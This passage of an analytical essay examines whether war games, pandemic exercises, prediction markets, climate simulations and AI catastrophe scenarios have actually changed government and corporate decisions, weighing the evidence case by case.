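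The Hoover Institution claims that the games predicted the dates of both events. Even an exact match would be weak evidence of foresight, because war game organisers usually choose the scenario's dates. These organisers worked for the Joint Chiefs, whose staff were helping to plan the real bombing.

In February 1965, Bundy recommended sustained bombing in a memo to Johnson. He put the chance of success between 25% and 75%, and argued that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, partly because nobody could then accuse the United States of not having done all it could. Someone who reasoned this way could accept the games' result and still choose to bomb, so the decision to bomb doesn't show that officials ignored the warning.

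A later game was held too late to affect one of the war's main decisions. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, the game ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, and no player ranked above major general or the civilian equivalent. On 28 July, Johnson announced that he was raising US forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

### Crimson Contagion

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that starts in China and reaches the United States through travellers. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The department's draft report that October described too little money, a shortage of domestic factories for protective equipment, and confusion over which agency was in charge. COVID-19 exposed many of the same problems within months. When the *New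 York Times* published the draft in March 2020, the exercise became a famous example of an ignored warning.

Officials had less than three months between the report and the first public news of the new disease in Wuhan, and nobody could have built a mask industry in that time. They could have settled which agency was in charge, but the later confusion suggests that they did not. President Donald Trump did not take part in the exercise, so the claim that he personally disregarded it would need evidence that someone had told him the results.

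The White House told the *New York Times* that it had responded to Crimson Contagion with an executive order on influenza vaccines in September 2019. The order does not mention the exercise, and it came only about five weeks after the main session, which suggests that officials were already working on it. The claim that the exercise influenced the order is no better documented than the claim that officials neglected the exercise.

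### Forecasting inside government

The first large US attempt to use a prediction market in government ended before anyone could trade. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency was preparing a market on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

From 2010 until about 2020, intelligence agencies ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, where analysts traded for points instead of money. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that the market's forecasts were more accurate than those in conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. But the reports mostly expressed probabilities in words, so five analysts had to estimate the numbers the writers had meant. The psychologist David Mandel replied that it was too soon to say which was more accurate,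 because the comparison depended on those estimates.

A 2015 comparison tested volunteers in Tetlock and Mellers's research project against a classified prediction market, where analysts had access to secret information. The best method of combining the volunteers' forecasts scored about a third better than the classified market. Volunteers who traded in their own prediction market did about as well as the analysts, so much of the gap probably came from the method of combining forecasts. This comparison is the source of the common claim that amateur superforecasters beat analysts with secret information by about 30%.

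Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz studied why the classified market had so little influence, and attributed this more to bureaucratic obstacles than to the market's accuracy. Analysts build their careers on written assessments, and trading was an extra task. A price also comes without reasons, so an official who sees that a coup is 30% likely doesn't learn which generals are involved or what might stop them.

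A more accurate forecast may also leave the best decision unchanged. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs 10 million dollars and being caught there by a coup would cost 100 million. If evacuation would prevent the whole loss, an official who cares only about the expected cost should evacuate whenever

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of a coup, *C* the cost of evacuating and *L* the loss. Here the threshold is 10%. If the market moves her estimate from 30% to a more accurate 40%, she should evacuate either way. A move from 12% to 8% is smaller but changes the decision.

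In 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Obama reportedly called it a 50–50 chance and ordered the raid. A prediction market could have replaced the conflicting estimates with a single number, but he might well have made the same decision at any number in that range.

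The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. In about a year, some 1,300 people used it to make more than 10,000 forecasts. Officials will therefore use such a platform, but these figures don't measure whether ministers act on the results.

### Politicians' statements after En-ROADS

Elected politicians leave a much fuller public record than intelligence agencies do. In a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Cheney (2023) used politicians' public statements to study the effects of sessions with the climate simulator En-ROADS. Her adviser, Juliette Rooney-Varga, had led several of the evaluations that found gains in participants' knowledge and motivation.

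*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, compares 140 policymakers who had used the simulator with 447 who had not. The researchers collected 1,678,502 tweets from the two groups. *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, which covers a wider project with more than 1,500 leaders, reports a preliminary finding that policymakers wrote about climate change in a more positive tone and with a more sophisticated vocabulary after the sessions.

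Suppose climate tweets rise from 4% to 6% of all tweets among politicians who attend a session, and from 4% to 5% among those who don't. The rise is one percentage point larger among attendees, but the session caused that difference only if both groups would otherwise have changed equally. Politicians chose whether to attend, and someone who accepts an invitation to a climate workshop may already be preparing a climate bill. This design can therefore establish only "associations", the word used in Cheney's title.

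A change in tone may also have little to do with policy. In *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*, Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2023) examined tweets from the six months before the 2020 election and found no link between how often members of Congress tweeted about climate change and how they voted on it.

Votes and spending would be better evidence. *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* describes a plan to compare leaders' statements and legislative work in the year before a workshop with those in the year after. By then, more than 120 members of Congress had attended one. In interviews for the wider project, every participant said they intended to act, and one of the plans mentioned was a $100 million fund for clean technology. A fund of that size would be strong evidence of influence if documents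 showed that nobody had planned it before the workshop.

### Decisions about AI

The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Their planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models.

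The planning focused on educating members of Congress. Executives believed that regulation could not pass yet, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi reports that executives used scenarios but does not identify a decision they made differently as a result. AI companies were lobbying Congress long before these exercises, and they have a commercial interest in which laws follow a disaster. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Unlike most claims about AI catastrophes, this forecast can be checked by October 2027 if someone defines "major event" in advance. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that some security professionals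 consider the worst-case warnings overblown. One of them, Greg Notch of the security company Expel, called the idea of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

Government examples are more modest. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. In January 2025, it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The guide cites the exercises, but the agency had planned it before they began, so the exercises could have affected its contents but not the decision to write it. The guide also deals with present-day cybersecurity, not catastrophes decades away.

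Vice President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a longer-term scenario. No official decision appears to cite that scenario or a forecasting tournament as its reason.

### Whether fictional worst cases distort policy

Critics worry that scenarios like these will influence policy too much. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that companies accused of causing harm usually ask for more evidence, whereas AI executives warn that their products could end civilization. It argues that these warnings rely more on images from films such as *The Terminator* than on facts, and distract from harms already happening. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, a bill on rogue superintelligence could displace one on fraud or discrimination.

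In the headline experiments described earlier, reading about existential danger did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. This is some evidence against the critics, but it is harder for a committee to legislate on both than for people to worry about both.

Pandemic planning is a stronger example for the critics. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too much on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and their focus on influenza, though it was a real danger, led them to neglect a different one.

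In June 1983, the month of Proud Prophet, Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked Vessey whether this could happen, and Vessey reported a week later that the problem was worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. Specialists had been warning about the weakness since the 1960s, so the film probably gave him no new evidence, but it seems to have prompted him to ask.

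Defenders of worst-case scenarios also argue that policymakers cannot wait for evidence from past catastrophes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts' main difficulty is that they have not thought of many of the harms to which they would need to assign probabilities. They also describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. As a remedy, they propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining them with quantitative analysis.

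This is a good argument for writing scenarios, but it does not settle how much to spend on them. Suppose an everyday harm from AI kills 1,000 people a year, or 10,000 over a decade, while an imagined catastrophe would kill 100 million. A 0.1% chance of the catastrophe in that decade means 100,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the everyday harm. A 0.001% chance means only 1,000, and the scenario can't show which probability is right.

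Some precautions are worth taking at either probability. Spare electrical transformers would help after an attack by AI systems, an attack by ordinary criminals, or a bad storm. An official could fund them because of the storms alone, and debate the probabilities only for measures that would help solely in the imagined catastrophe.
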